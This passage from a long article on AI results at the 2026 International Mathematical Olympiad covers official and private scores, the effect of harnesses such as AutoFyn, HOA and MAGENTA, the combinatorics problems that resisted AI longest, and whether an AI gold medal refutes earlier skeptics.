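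Xiaohongshu did not say how long the time limit was. It was probably the contestants' 4.5 hours per paper, because the deadlines NVIDIA describes in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* are consistent with that. NVIDIA's entry got 30 official marks.

Withholding the problems from AI companies until the students had finished protects the contest, since no company can leak a solution. But AI systems then start work when people may already be discussing the problems online, so a ban on internet access would matter. NVIDIA's system had no internet access, but it is unclear whether the rules required this. It is also unclear how the organisers enforced the ban on human help, as they had said in 2025 that they could not check whether entrants had followed it.

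The IMO does not appear to have published its rules for AI entries, a statement on their results or a list of the companies that took part. At least three companies received official marks. Others may have entered, scored badly and not announced their results.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), another contest for school students, was more open about its 2026 competition for AI models. Its published rules required organisations to register between 1 June and 15 July (IOAI, 2026). Organisations received the tasks at the start of each human round, had six hours to submit on each of two days, and had to keep the tasks private until a date set by the organisers. Advance registration was one of the conditions that Joseph Myers had proposed for a fair IMO test in 2023.

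It is also unclear when the IMO allowed companies to announce their scores. Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced theirs two days after the contest ended, based on the closing date given in Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In 2025, many coordinators had wanted developers to wait at least a week.

OpenAI, whose early announcement caused that dispute, is now a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association. According to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*, the company offered the 2026 gold medallists a year's subscription to ChatGPT Pro.

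### Perfect scores and their markers

| Result | Who marked the proofs | Marks out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Celia (Huawei) | IMO organisers, by the companies' account | 42 |
| dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | IMO organisers, by the companies' account | 42 |
| Axiom Math's prover | AI agents, in a private test | 42 |
| One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI | AI agents, in the same private test | 42 |
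| Best contestants (7 of 666) | IMO coordinators | 42 |
| Gold cutoff | | 29 |
| Median contestant | IMO coordinators | 16 |

The official marks are the strongest evidence of the four machine results. They also leave little room to dispute partial credit, because a total of 42 requires six complete proofs.

Neither company has given much detail about its system. Chen reports that dots-note-3.0 is still in beta and is the lightest of three models in its family. Xiaohongshu promised to release it openly "in the near future", which would let outsiders try to repeat the score. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, an anonymous summary and so a weak source, names openPangu 2.0 Pro as the model behind Celia, Huawei's AI assistant, which is called Xiaoyi in Chinese. The model has 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active at a time. The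 summary also credits "tool collaboration". If Celia used tools such as a calculator or a programming language during the test, it had help that contestants and NVIDIA's entry did not.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, ran the private test. He gave the problems to four systems and reported on LinkedIn that all of them scored 42. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, adds that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, and criticizes much of the press for treating these scores as equal to the official ones. Language models tend to mark too generously, as MathArena found on the 2026 USAMO. Anthropic's model was also one of the four tested, so at least one system was marked by agents based on the same or a closely related model.

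Axiom's score depends less on the graders because its system, AxiomProver, writes its proofs in Lean. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the system receives a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and then develops a proof. The remaining doubt is whether the translation is faithful to the original problem.

An earlier contest, the December 2025 Putnam, gives an idea of AxiomProver's speed. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor gave the company the problems as each part of the exam began. AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists times of 110, 185 and 165 minutes for the first three problems. The third proof ran to 1,333 lines. Students get three hours for six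 problems, so AxiomProver must have worked on several at once.

### A gold-level score for 12 cents

The coding-software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems to find the cheapest way to reach a gold-level score. It used a minimal version of a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when it should check its work or try again. Each model got the problem, one instruction to submit its best complete solution, and a single tool for submitting it. Cline told the models not to use the internet and checked the records of their runs.

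GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each proof without being told which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. They had a marking scheme and reference solutions, including some in Lean.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
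| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are active for each token. According to Cline, it has no special olympiad training. Its 30 marks would have been enough for gold, at about 1/140 of the price of Claude Fable 5.

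The claim to gold is weaker than it looks because it depends on partial credit. The model solved three problems completely and got its other nine marks for incomplete solutions to P2, P3 and P6. Human markers rarely give 3 or 4 marks for such solutions, although the 2026 coordinators gave some. Without partial credit, as in the Grand Challenge, the total would be 21, below the silver cutoff of 23. Losing just two marks would also have reduced the medal to silver, and NVIDIA's automatic graders had overrated the company's own attempts at P3 and P6 by two marks in total.

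Cline kept the best of several attempts at each problem, so perhaps no single run scored 30. For example, if one run earned 7, 4, 0, 7, 7 and 2 marks (27 in total) and another earned 7, 1, 3, 7, 7 and 0 (25 in total), neither would win gold, but taking the better mark on each problem would give 30. The 12 cents covered only one run.

The table is more reliable for the strongest and weakest models, whose results depend less on the choice of attempts. Four open-weight models scored 30 marks or more, each with at least three complete solutions, while no public model in MathArena's 2025 test had averaged more than 16. The two exams differed in difficulty and marking, but the gap is large.

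Kimi K3 got 42 marks in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, even though Cline kept the model's best attempts. More generous marking in Das's test, luck or a different harness could explain the seven-mark difference. The next three studies varied the harness.

### The same model in a different harness

A harness can raise a score by letting a model try again and by catching its errors. An idealised harness that allows four independent attempts at a problem and always recognises a correct proof succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, where *p* is the model's chance of success on a single attempt.

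| Chance in one attempt | Chance with the harness | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 87% | 3.3 |
| 98% | almost 100% | 0.1 |

The gain is large only for problems the model can solve some of the time. Real harnesses misjudge some proofs, but they can also use the errors they find to guide the next attempt.

Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026), in *AutoFyn Technical Report*, tested five models on the 2026 problems, which appeared after all the models' training had ended. They compared each company's own coding agent, a harness that lets a model run programs and edit files, with their system AutoFyn. AutoFyn works in rounds:

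1. A coordinating model reads a short record of earlier rounds and decides what to try next.
2. It assigns other copies of the model to explore ideas, plan a proof, write it and review it.
3. The copies look for counterexamples to the proof's claims in small or extreme cases, and use algebra software to look for errors in its calculations.
4. AutoFyn saves what worked and what failed, ends the session, and starts the next round with only this record.

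The fresh start matters because models use some parts of a very long text better than others, and because an early mistake can cause errors in the reasoning that follows. The checks in the third step can refute a claim but cannot show that a whole proof is sound.

For the final marks, each solution was audited by a model other than the one that wrote it, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A solution got 7 marks only if it was complete, and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. The figures for the last three models are averages of three runs.

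| Model | Company's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, rose from a bronze-level average to a gold-level one. Claude Fable 5, which was Anthropic's most capable generally available model according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5, had no room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-mark gain is probably too small to mean much, since it appears to come from one run in each harness.

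The three weaker models did not solve P3 in any of their 18 runs. With AutoFyn, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 34.7 marks, or 104 over three runs, one mark short of five complete solutions in every run. AutoFyn therefore seems to have made the model reliable on the problems it could solve without helping it solve P3.

Most of the report's writers work for the company that develops AutoFyn. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which of AutoFyn's features produced the gains, because the harnesses differed in running time, tools, ability to look things up and number of agents. The ability to look things up is a particular concern because solutions to the 2026 problems were online by then, and the report does not specify whether any system could search the web.

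### An open model with a reviewer and Lean

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, used Lean to check the proofs, so their scores do not depend on a human grader's judgment. In their harness, HOA, a worker agent writes a proof, and a reviewer agent compares it with the original problem and lists the faults. The reviewer cannot edit the proof or see the worker's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the worker's mistakes. The worker must address every fault before the next review.

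When the worker lacks a fact, it can search a collection of theorems from earlier accepted proofs. A program called Comparator checks the proof with Lean's kernel and makes sure that the worker has not altered the theorem or added forbidden assumptions. HOA accepts a proof only if both the reviewer and Comparator approve it.

Zhang and colleagues used Lean versions of the six IMO problems that Axiom Math had published, and gave no partial credit. They compared HOA with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in a mode that keeps working towards a set goal. They also ran a test on 50 problems from PutnamBench, the collection of undergraduate contest problems, but called those results provisional.

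| Model | IMO 2026, Codex | IMO 2026, HOA | 50 Putnam problems, model alone | 50 Putnam problems, Codex | 50 Putnam problems, HOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, went from solving four IMO problems to solving all six, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at four. The effect was much larger on the Putnam problems, partly because a model alone cannot run Lean and correct its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol needed little more than Codex on these problems, while Kimi K3 solved almost none of them without HOA.

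Some of the gain comes from extra computing. On 100 problems from Lean-Eval, a test of research-level theorems, GPT-5.6 with Codex stopped improving after about 30 hours, with 34 solved. With HOA, it had solved 63 after 150 hours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the longer runs use more computing, and that differences in time and tools may affect the comparison. They do not claim that the IMO runs kept to the contestants' time limit. The models also received the problems already translated into formal statements.

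### Prose reasoning with Lean as a critic

A system that starts from the English text has to do that translation itself. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, describe a pipeline that does this, using several models:

1. A reasoning model solves the problem in prose and gives an answer.
2. A second model writes a Lean statement that contains this answer.
3. A judge compares the statement with the original problem and rejects it if it omits a condition, changes a number or makes the problem trivial.
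4. A prover turns the prose solution into a Lean proof.
5. If Lean rejects the proof, a judge decides whether the mathematics or only the code is wrong. A mistake in the mathematics goes back to the reasoning model, and a mistake in the code goes back to the prover.

On one AIME problem, the reasoning model answered π⁷ instead of π⁶. The wrong answer could not be proved, so the pipeline sent the failed attempt back to the model, which corrected the exponent.

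MAGENTA solved all six 2026 IMO problems with K2-Horizon-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. Leang and colleagues believe this is the smallest reasoning model to have done so. MAGENTA also used larger models. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the Lean statements, and the judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Cline used for its 12-cent score.

The small model needed an average of 5.7 corrections to its mathematics per problem. When the researchers turned off the feedback and generated eight to 16 independent proofs, the pipeline solved only one of the six problems. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, eight attempts would solve a problem with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, so the chance per attempt on most of these problems was probably below 10%. Lean's error messages let the pipeline find proofs that more attempts alone would rarely have produced.

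MAGENTA's weak point is that it writes the Lean statements it proves, and these may not match the original problems. Leang and colleagues measured this risk on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME by removing the judge that compares the statements with the problems. Without the judge, the pipeline produced 11 verified proofs, five of them for wrong answers. With it, the pipeline produced 19, all for right answers. The AIME answer key exposes such errors. An answer key would not be enough for IMO problems, which also require a proof, because a Lean statement can contain the right answer but be easier to prove than the original problem.

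Leang and colleagues also noticed that the prose explanations of the IMO solutions did not always match the Lean proofs, and added another judge to look for gaps. Nobody marked the explanations by IMO standards, so the six solutions are weaker evidence than the official scores of Huawei and Xiaohongshu. They are also weaker evidence than HOA's results, because HOA used statements that it had not written itself.

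### When a harness adds nothing

Claude Fable 5 gained nothing from AutoFyn because it already had full marks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well short of full marks but solved no more IMO problems with HOA than with Codex, probably because repeated review could not supply an idea that the model was unable to find. A harness is most useful between these extremes, where a model sometimes finds the right argument but makes a faulty step or fails to recognise that the argument is right.

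The best harness also depends on the model. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) reports that, outside olympiads, one harness came first with an Opus model and another with a GPT model. Improving the harness mainly made results more reliable and did little to raise the best performance, similar to AutoFyn's effect on the three weaker models.

A score for a model in a harness measures the two together. Kimi K3's results on the 2026 paper range from four problems solved to all six, and GLM 5.2's range from about 21 marks to 32, though neither model changed.

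## The problems that resisted AI longest

Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve two problems at the 2024 IMO, and no system solved P6 in 2025. All three were combinatorics problems. In 2026 several systems scored full marks, but many weaker models failed to solve P3, a game about dividing a stick. Combinatorics may have been AI's last weak subject, or the hardest problems in those years may just have happened to be in combinatorics.

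### A counting sequence and a snail

P3 of 2024 concerned an infinite sequence of positive integers. After some point, each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4 and so on, with 1 in every even position and growing numbers in the odd positions. Contestants had to prove that, whatever the starting numbers, at least one of the two subsequences, the odd-position terms or the even-position terms, eventually repeats in a cycle.

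Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, pictures the sequence as towers of blocks, with a new block added to tower *k* whenever the term *k* appears. Large and small terms eventually alternate, and the small ones depend only on the height differences between a few towers. Those differences stay within fixed limits, so the same combination must recur, and the small terms then cycle. A solver has to invent the towers, which are not part of the problem statement, or something equivalent.

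P5 of 2024 was the snail problem that Chen marked. Turbo the snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column, so exactly one column is free. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, but he remembers what he has seen. Trying the columns one by one could take 2,023 attempts, but he needs only 3 to guarantee a crossing, even on much larger grids.

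On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. If the monster is not at the edge, he can go round it on either side and continue down its column, which contains no other monster. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of the two routes is open. If the monster is at the edge, he descends in a staircase away from it. A second monster on the staircase ends that attempt, but the cells he has already crossed give him a safe way back to the first monster's column.

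### Tiles on a grid

In Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. Contestants had to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

The natural idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered. On a 4 by 4 grid this takes six tiles, but another arrangement takes five. Dots mark uncovered squares, and each letter is one tile:

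```
six tiles          five tiles

.  A  A  A         A  .  B  B
B  .  C  C         A  C  C  .
B  D  .  E         .  C  C  D
B  D  F  .         E  E  .  D
```

On an *n* by *n* grid, the diagonal arrangement needs 2(*n* − 1) tiles, or 4,048 for *n* = 2025. According to Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025), the true minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up. The two formulas agree for *n* = 2 and *n* = 3, so a solver who tests only those grids will seem to confirm the wrong one.

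For *n* = 2025 the minimum is 2,112. Since 2025 = 45², the five-tile pattern extends to 44² = 1,936 square tiles, each 45 by 45, with 176 smaller tiles around the edges. Chen notes that the same pattern is on the floor of Sunshine Coast airport, the airport closest to the exam.

A complete solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. The shortest known proof relies on the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, according to *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems for testing AI. The proof lists the column of each uncovered square, row by row, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3 for the five-tile arrangement. The longest increasing sequence that can be left after crossing out some of the numbers has length *a*, and the longest decreasing one has length *b*. Here both are 2. The theorem guarantees that *ab* is at least *n*, the length of the full list.

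The next step is to show that every arrangement needs at least *n* + *a* + *b* − 3 tiles. One way is to mark cells beside the uncovered squares so that no tile contains two marks. If the two longest sequences share an uncovered square, that square gets four marks around it, the other members of the sequences get two each, and every remaining uncovered square gets one. The total is *n* + *a* + *b* + 1, but four marks fall outside the grid. When the sequences share no square, the proof needs an extra argument. For *n* = 2025, *ab* ≥ 2025 forces *a* + *b* ≥ 90, so there are at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112 tiles. The worst case is the diagonal, where *a* = 2025 and *b* = 1 give 4,048.

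Each step is short once found, but nothing in a question about tiles suggests listing columns and looking for increasing sequences. A solver who believes the answer is 4,048 is also trying to prove something false. MathArena's marking scheme gave one mark for a construction with the right number of tiles, and no model earned it. Epoch AI inferred from this that no language model had found 2,112, so the models had failed before they reached the lower bound.

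### Contestants on the same problems

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 P3 | Combinatorics | Very few of 609 | AlphaProof failed |
| 2024 P5 | Combinatorics | About a third | AlphaProof failed |
| 2024 P6 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2025 P6 | Combinatorics | 6 of 630 | Every system failed |
| 2026 P3 | Combinatorics | At least 8 of 666 | The strongest models solved it |

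The mismatch between human and AI performance was largest in 2024. AlphaProof could not solve the snail problem, which around 200 contestants solved, but it did solve an algebra problem that only five contestants managed.

Epoch AI examined AlphaProof's solution to P6. A person would establish general properties of the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice, and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly in a long case analysis. The organisers' guide for markers lists seven solutions to P6, and none resembles AlphaProof's. Epoch AI attributes AlphaProof's failures on P3 and P5 to the lack of such a route, because a solver could make no progress on them without understanding some deeper structure. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model working without Lean, also failed on P5, the snail problem, in all 100 of Epoch AI's attempts.

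### Ratings for the 2025 paper

Chen also rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale called MOHS. Epoch AI treats 30 as medium-hard, 40 as hard and 50 as "brutal". The ratings are one coach's judgement of what contestants find difficult, but they allow comparisons between years.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 |
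| P3 | Number theory | 25 |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 |
| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 |

The 2025 paper had five problems rated 25 or lower and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other paper has had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems have been rated 50. Because the 2025 paper had nothing in between, its results placed AI's ability only somewhere between medium and extremely hard problems. The five solved problems set no new record for difficulty, since Google had announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved the 2024 P6, rated 40. Epoch AI did credit the new models with reliability, since each had one submission per problem and left no logical gap in five proofs.

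Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that the mix of problems could decide the medal. Eight of the previous ten contests had included at least one hard combinatorics problem, but only three had included two as hard as the snail problem. Epoch AI also gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve P3 or P6, or produce a clearly creative solution. Two language models then solved P3, which was unusually easy, but Epoch AI found that their solutions followed the same straightforward path as human ones.

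P1 supports the idea that combinatorics is awkward for machines even when it is easy for people. The problem asks how many of the *n* lines covering a triangular array of points, with *n* on each side, can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. The main step is showing that for *n* ≥ 4 one line must run along a side. The outer edge has 3(*n* − 1) points, and any other line covers at most two of them, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n*, which is too few. Removing the line along the side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen explains this reduction in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models wrote paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. No public model solved the problem in MathArena's test, although contestants found it by far the easiest on the paper.

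### The stick game of 2026

*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) does not label P3 by subject. The problem belongs to combinatorics, even though its lengths are real numbers, because it is a two-player game and Chen's solution uses a graph and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two).

Liu Bang marks up to *n* points on a stick of length 1, and then Xiang Yu marks up to *n* more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, with Liu Bang first. Contestants had to find the largest share Liu Bang can guarantee. The answer is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which he gets by placing his marks so that they divide the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on. For *n* = 2, his marks divide it into lengths of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and he is guaranteed 4/7.

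Xiang Yu tries to create pairs of equal pieces, because the players then take one each and only the unpaired remainder gives Liu Bang a lead. The tempting strategy of looking at the two longest pieces at each step, and either halving the longest or cutting it to match the other, can fail. Chen gives a counterexample, scaled to a total length of 31, in which Liu Bang's pieces are 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. Xiang Yu should be able to hold the lead to 1, but every way of following the strategy leaves a lead of at least 1.01.

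Comparing groups of pieces works far better. The pieces of 6.42, 4.34 and 2.09 total 12.85, just over the longest piece's 12.80. Xiang Yu can therefore cut the longest piece into 6.42, 4.34 and 2.04, trim 0.05 from the piece of 2.09 and halve the piece of 5.35. That uses his four cuts and leaves a lead of 0.05. In general, the *n* + 1 pieces have 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible groups, including the empty one, with totals between 0 and 1. By the pigeonhole principle, two totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), and Xiang Yu balances those two groups. The tempting strategy misses the target by only 1% in Chen's example, so a marker could easily accept a proof based on it.

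Contestants also found P3 hard. Two members of the US team, which came second, solved it fully. According to the IMO, the Swiss team scored 7, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0 on it, and the contestant who scored 7 got 0 on P2. The weaker models that Hasan and colleagues tested never solved P3.

### Testing the explanations

One explanation for the failures is that combinatorics is hard to express in Lean. *CombiBench* (2025), a set of 100 problems that includes nearly every IMO combinatorics problem since 2000, attributes the difficulty to a shortage of benchmarks and theorem libraries. For example, mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has no ready-made definition of a snail with a memory. This may have hurt AlphaProof, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's and Google's models, which worked in prose, still failed P6 in 2025.

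The formal benchmarks don't show that combinatorics is unusually hard for AI either. The prover tested by Liu and colleagues solved about 10% of CombiBench but only 3% of FIMO, which is mostly algebra and number theory. CombiBench includes some school-level problems, so this doesn't show that combinatorics is easier, but the provers were clearly weak on hard problems in general. They have since improved a lot. By October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that their HOA harness had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench.

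Another explanation is that combinatorics has few standard methods, so solvers can't rely on recalled techniques. ComBench, which tests combinatorics, offers some support. The best model on it, GPT-5.5, scored 65.4%, compared with about 98% on the 2026 USAMO, which covers several subjects. The gap is approximate, because a language model marked the proofs and humans audited only a sample. The ComBench problems date from 2000 to 2025, so models could have seen solutions in training, yet all ten models failed 2025's P6. Among the proofs that lost marks, 41.2% lacked the central idea and 20% proved or optimized the wrong thing. Errors in the argument, such as false lemmas and incomplete cases, accounted for about a quarter.

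The evidence that AI struggles to invent constructions is mixed. Half the problems in ComBench require the model to write out an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, which a program then checks. If the object fails the check, a high mark for the proof is lowered. The four best models all scored higher on these problems than on the other half, which asked only for a proof.

| Model | Proof only | Proof and checked construction |
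|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.4% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.8% | 52.6% |

The two halves contain different problems, so the second may simply be easier. But when the researchers sorted all 100 problems by topic, existence and construction problems were the hardest for each of these models, and counting and graph theory problems were the easiest. Models seem to do worst when they have to choose what kind of object to look for. This fits P6 from 2025, where a model that keeps to the diagonal pattern misses the better one.

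The 2026 contest is the best test of whether the weakness in combinatorics persists, and its results mostly suggest that models struggle with problems because of their difficulty rather than their subject. In Cline's test of eight models, exactly two earned full marks on each of P2, P3 and P6. P2 is geometry, and P6 concerns a sequence in which each term shares a common factor with every earlier one, which is closer to number theory. Seven of the eight models solved P4, another two-player game, in which Mulan cuts up a paper triangle. NVIDIA's entry lost marks on P3, which is combinatorics, and on P6.

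The strongest systems' full marks in 2026 show that they can solve at least some hard olympiad combinatorics problems. P3 was the only such problem on the paper, however, so the scores do not show whether these systems could solve another problem like Matilda's tiles.

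## Whether gold was the milestone that skeptics had meant

Several AI systems scored full marks on the 2026 Olympiad paper, including its hard combinatorics problem. Whether that proves the skeptics wrong depends on what they said before July 2025, when machines first reached a gold-level score. People had made three different claims: that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) could not reach that score, that an AI gold would be a sign of general reasoning, and that it would matter for research mathematics.

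### What people said before July 2025

Kevin Buzzard, then on the IMO Grand Challenge team, voiced an early doubt to Quanta Magazine in September 2020. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes begins by multiplying all the known primes and adding 1, and Buzzard said, "You cannot get computers to get that idea." But he added that a computer might have thousands of ideas and reject them until it stumbled on the right one, and then "maybe we can do the IMO Grand Challenge".

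Flat denials that AI would ever win gold are easier to find secondhand. In November 2023, David Renshaw wrote on the Lean forum, whose public record is the Zulip Chat Archive, that a lot of people were saying an AI gold was "just never going to happen". He thought part of the point of the AIMO Prize was to prove them wrong. He named nobody, so it is unclear whether they were ruling out gold for deep learning, for any machine, or only for the next few years.

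The hopeful statements are better documented. Quanta Magazine wrote in the same 2020 article that an AI that excelled at the IMO would have "matched an important dimension of human cognition". By May 2024 the AIMO Prize had suggested that the IMO could represent "a new Turing Test" and put a gold medallist's chance of winning a Fields Medal at 50 times that of a typical Cambridge PhD graduate.

The forum post *AI achieves silver medal standard* quotes Paul Christiano as saying, when he made his bet in early 2022, that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The increase would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating an AI gold as about twice as likely if such AI was near as if it was not, which makes it real but far from decisive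 evidence.

Others had urged caution before the gold medals. In the 2021 thread that Rute began, Daniel Selsam asked researchers who did well on old problems not to "over-claim until you do well on a fresh IMO". Just before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric". In his view, a gold from a language model would mean that such models were getting better at proofs, which would help mathematicians but would not clearly do more. He was waiting for creative problem-solving, because it would show how far AI can go beyond its training data.

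### The claim that deep learning could not do it

This claim is wrong. Two language models each solved five new problems in July 2025, and IMO coordinators confirmed one model's marks. The objections about computing power and selection apply to the comparison with contestants, not to the proofs.

Buzzard's narrower doubt, about ideas, lasted longer. The 2025 results mostly fitted it, since no system found the better tiling in P6 and Epoch AI thought the proofs of the other problems were straightforward. The 2026 results fit it less well, because the strongest models solved the stick game in P3, which calls for comparing sums of whole groups of pieces, although nothing in the question suggests doing so. However, NVIDIA's system began each problem with 384 attempts and discarded nearly all of them, which is close to the route Buzzard had described in 2020. One can still argue that generating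 and rejecting ideas is different from having one, but that is no longer a reason to expect machines to fail at olympiads.

### Gold as a sign of general reasoning

A gold-level score does not require a general reasoner. AlphaProof only proves statements in Lean, and together with a geometry program it came within one mark of gold in 2024. A year later, two Lean provers solved the same five problems as the language models. A reader therefore has to know how a system got its score before drawing conclusions from it.

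OpenAI claimed that its methods were general. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, and Ernest Davis objected to this claim in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). They wrote that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so there was little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work elsewhere. The strange style of OpenAI's proofs also suggested to them that the system was not a standard language model.

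Some later evidence favors OpenAI's view. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Cline says had no special olympiad training, scored 30 marks on the 2026 paper in Cline's test, though the partial credit was generous. But models that did well at olympiads still tried to prove false statements in MathArena's BrokenArXiv test.

The AIMO Prize's comparison with Fields medallists doesn't help much either, because it is about people, and a teenager who wins gold usually has other qualities that make a mathematician. Even among people the link is weak. Marcus and Davis note that many top mathematicians did not do well in contests and that many top scorers became competent but not stellar mathematicians.

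The dispute has continued as the results have improved. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, commented on hundreds of research results that OpenAI released that October. He thought the system could be a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Both think that mathematics suits these methods because a program can check the answer. The open question is how much other work can be checked this way, and Yudkowsky worries that AI research can be.

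### The Grand Challenge, rule by rule

Users of the Lean forum began arguing about the challenge's rules on the day of Google's announcement. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, called the result very impressive but thought it did not qualify because the model was proprietary. Another user suggested that the committee relax the open-source and Lean rules, since the IMO had already verified the proofs. Thaman answered that "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". Buzzard then wrote that the intent was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

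His account agrees with the published rules, but Selsam had been willing to relax both rules since 2021, so the proposal was not purely an afterthought. Google and OpenAI probably won the challenge as Selsam reads it, but not as Buzzard does. Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, thought nobody was claiming to have met the presumed conditions.

The table compares the language models of 2025 and three results from 2026 with the rules on the IMO Grand Challenge page. HOA is the harness that adds a reviewer and a Lean checker to a model.

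| Rule | OpenAI and Google, 2025 | NVIDIA, 2026 | AxiomProver, 2026 | Kimi K3 with HOA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof both in Lean | No | No | Proof only | Yes |
| Gold without partial credit | Yes, 35 | No, 28 | Yes, 42 | Yes, 42 |
| 4.5 hours for each paper | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not claimed |
| Open source and public before the contest | No | Now public, timing unclear | Not reported | Open-weight model, tested after the contest |
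| No internet | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lean check within ten minutes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported |

The Lean provers of 2025 either missed the time limit or left unclear whether they had met it. ByteDance finished its fifth proof four days after the deadline. Harmonic did not say how long its system took, but Emily Riehl's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* in Scientific American reports that the Lean systems needed days.

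NVIDIA's 2026 entry is the most open of those officially marked, but without its two marks of partial credit it would have been one mark short of gold. Its proofs were also in prose rather than a formal language.

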